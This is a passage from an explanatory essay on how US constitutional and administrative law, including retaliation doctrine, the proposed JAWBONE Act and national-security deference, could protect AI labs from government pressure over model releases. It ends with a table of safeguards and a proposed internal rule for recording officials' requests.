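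Plaintiffs still have to show that the official caused the harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a case about pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs couldn't tie the removal of their posts to officials rather than to the companies' own policies. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech, which makes it harder for AI labs to bring such a case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, which the government had restricted through export controls. A lab could argue that it also protects a model's weights, but weights are not written by people or meant for people to read.

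Retaliation claims are easier for a lab that has spoken publicly. The lab must show that it engaged in protected speech and that the speech was a reason for a serious penalty. The government can then win by proving it would have acted the same way without the speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court extended protection against retaliation to a rubbish hauler whose county contract ended after he criticised local officials. A lab that privately rejects a contract term has a weaker claim, because it may have said nothing that the First Amendment protects. The two courts in Anthropic's case split over this distinction.

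The government may attach conditions to money and contracts, but it can't use them to control how the recipient exercises its constitutional rights outside the work being funded or bought. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could control how groups spent federal money for fighting AIDS, but could not make them adopt a policy opposing prostitution. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon can decide how it uses the models it buys, but shouldn't be able to require a supplier to stop criticising military AI.

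A related rule might cover demands for shares or revenue. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a demand for money in return for a building permit must be related and roughly proportionate to the project's effects. A chipmaker could argue that a 25% revenue share fails this test because the payment doesn't reduce the security risk. But the rule concerns land-use permits, so a judge would have to extend it to export licences.

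### The bill against jawboning

In June 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act. The bill would cover coercing, or trying to coerce, social media companies, broadcasters and AI providers into adding, altering or removing content, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The JAWBONE Act*. Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026) explains that victims could seek damages even if the censorship failed, and that agencies would have to give Congress certain communications with companies. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and it will lapse in January unless it passes before then.

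The bill addresses problems that have defeated earlier lawsuits. *Wyden, Cruz Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, notes that private messages are hard to uncover and that judges dismiss cases when the officials involved leave office. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for JAWBONE* (2026), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology supports the bill because coercion "too often escapes judicial review".

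However, the bill would give labs little protection for most safety judgements. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Endorses Bipartisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* describes it as a protection for speech. The bill would probably apply if an official threatened a lab to stop its chatbot from criticising the president, but probably not if an official wanted a whole model delayed for security testing or a limit on military use removed.

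### Why judges defer on national security

Judges usually accept the government's view of a security danger because they lack its intelligence reports and expertise, and because the Constitution gives command of the armed forces to the president. They also worry about the harm a wrong ruling could cause. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court removed limits on the navy's use of sonar in training, although the sonar might harm whales. The justices relied on senior officers' view that the limits would leave sailors less prepared. The same worry could arise with AI, because a judge who allows a dangerous model back on the market might be unable to undo the harm.

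Judges defer to officials mainly on how serious a danger is. They can still review whether officials used the right statute and followed fair procedures. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled that a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell wind farms near a navy site had a right to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it. But the ruling came 22 months after the order, and an AI lab would go through several generations of models in that time.

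### Two cases

The table shows how the safeguards apply to an 18-day written order, like the one in June 2026, and to an unrecorded phone call in which an official asks a chief executive to delay a model by two weeks.

| Safeguard | 18-day order | Unrecorded call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Can't lift the order | Not triggered unless someone tells the trustees |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Can't lift the order | Not triggered, since a delay doesn't need its approval |
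| Published criteria | Evidence that the model passed | May reveal an unexplained delay |
| Reserved uses in a contract | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| Outside assessors | Could report in time if they already had access | Might notice the delay, but not its cause |
| Duty to give reasons | Export controls are exempt | No final decision to review |
| Claims of coercion or retaliation | Possible, with evidence of motive | Possible in theory, but very hard to prove |
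| JAWBONE Act, if passed | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply |

The written order gives a lab something to challenge in court. Anthropic could have sued on June 13, the morning after the letter arrived, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal powers. In its Pentagon case, a judge granted temporary relief after 17 days and the final ruling took 171 days. At that speed, temporary relief would have come on June 30, the day the department lifted the restriction anyway, and a final ruling on December 1.

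A judge can issue a temporary restraining order much faster, sometimes within hours. But Anthropic would have needed a judge willing to put a model back on the market over a weekend, before the government had explained its security evidence. An independent report that the fault was minor might have helped, if assessors had finished it within a few days. Once officials lifted the restriction, a court could have dismissed the case because nothing was left to block, although judges sometimes continue with a case if a short-lived measure is likely to recur. Even if Anthropic had won, it probably could not have recovered the lost sales, because the federal government is immune from many claims for money.

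The chief executive may agree to the delay before anyone else at the company knows about the phone call. Because the official made no explicit threat and the company complied, there is no penalty to challenge. The California attorney general could ask OpenAI about such calls at a quarterly meeting, but the delay would probably be over by then. If the official had instead asked OpenAI to release a model before its safety tests were finished, the safety committee could have refused.

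A lab could make the call easier to review with an internal rule. Anyone who received an official's request about a release would have to write it down the same day, note what powers the official had over the company, and send the note to the board's safety committee. The chief executive couldn't agree to the request until the committee had read the note. This would take little effort and would give the lab evidence if officials later punished it for refusing. But an executive who wanted to please the caller could still fail to record the call and describe the delay as an ordinary change of schedule.
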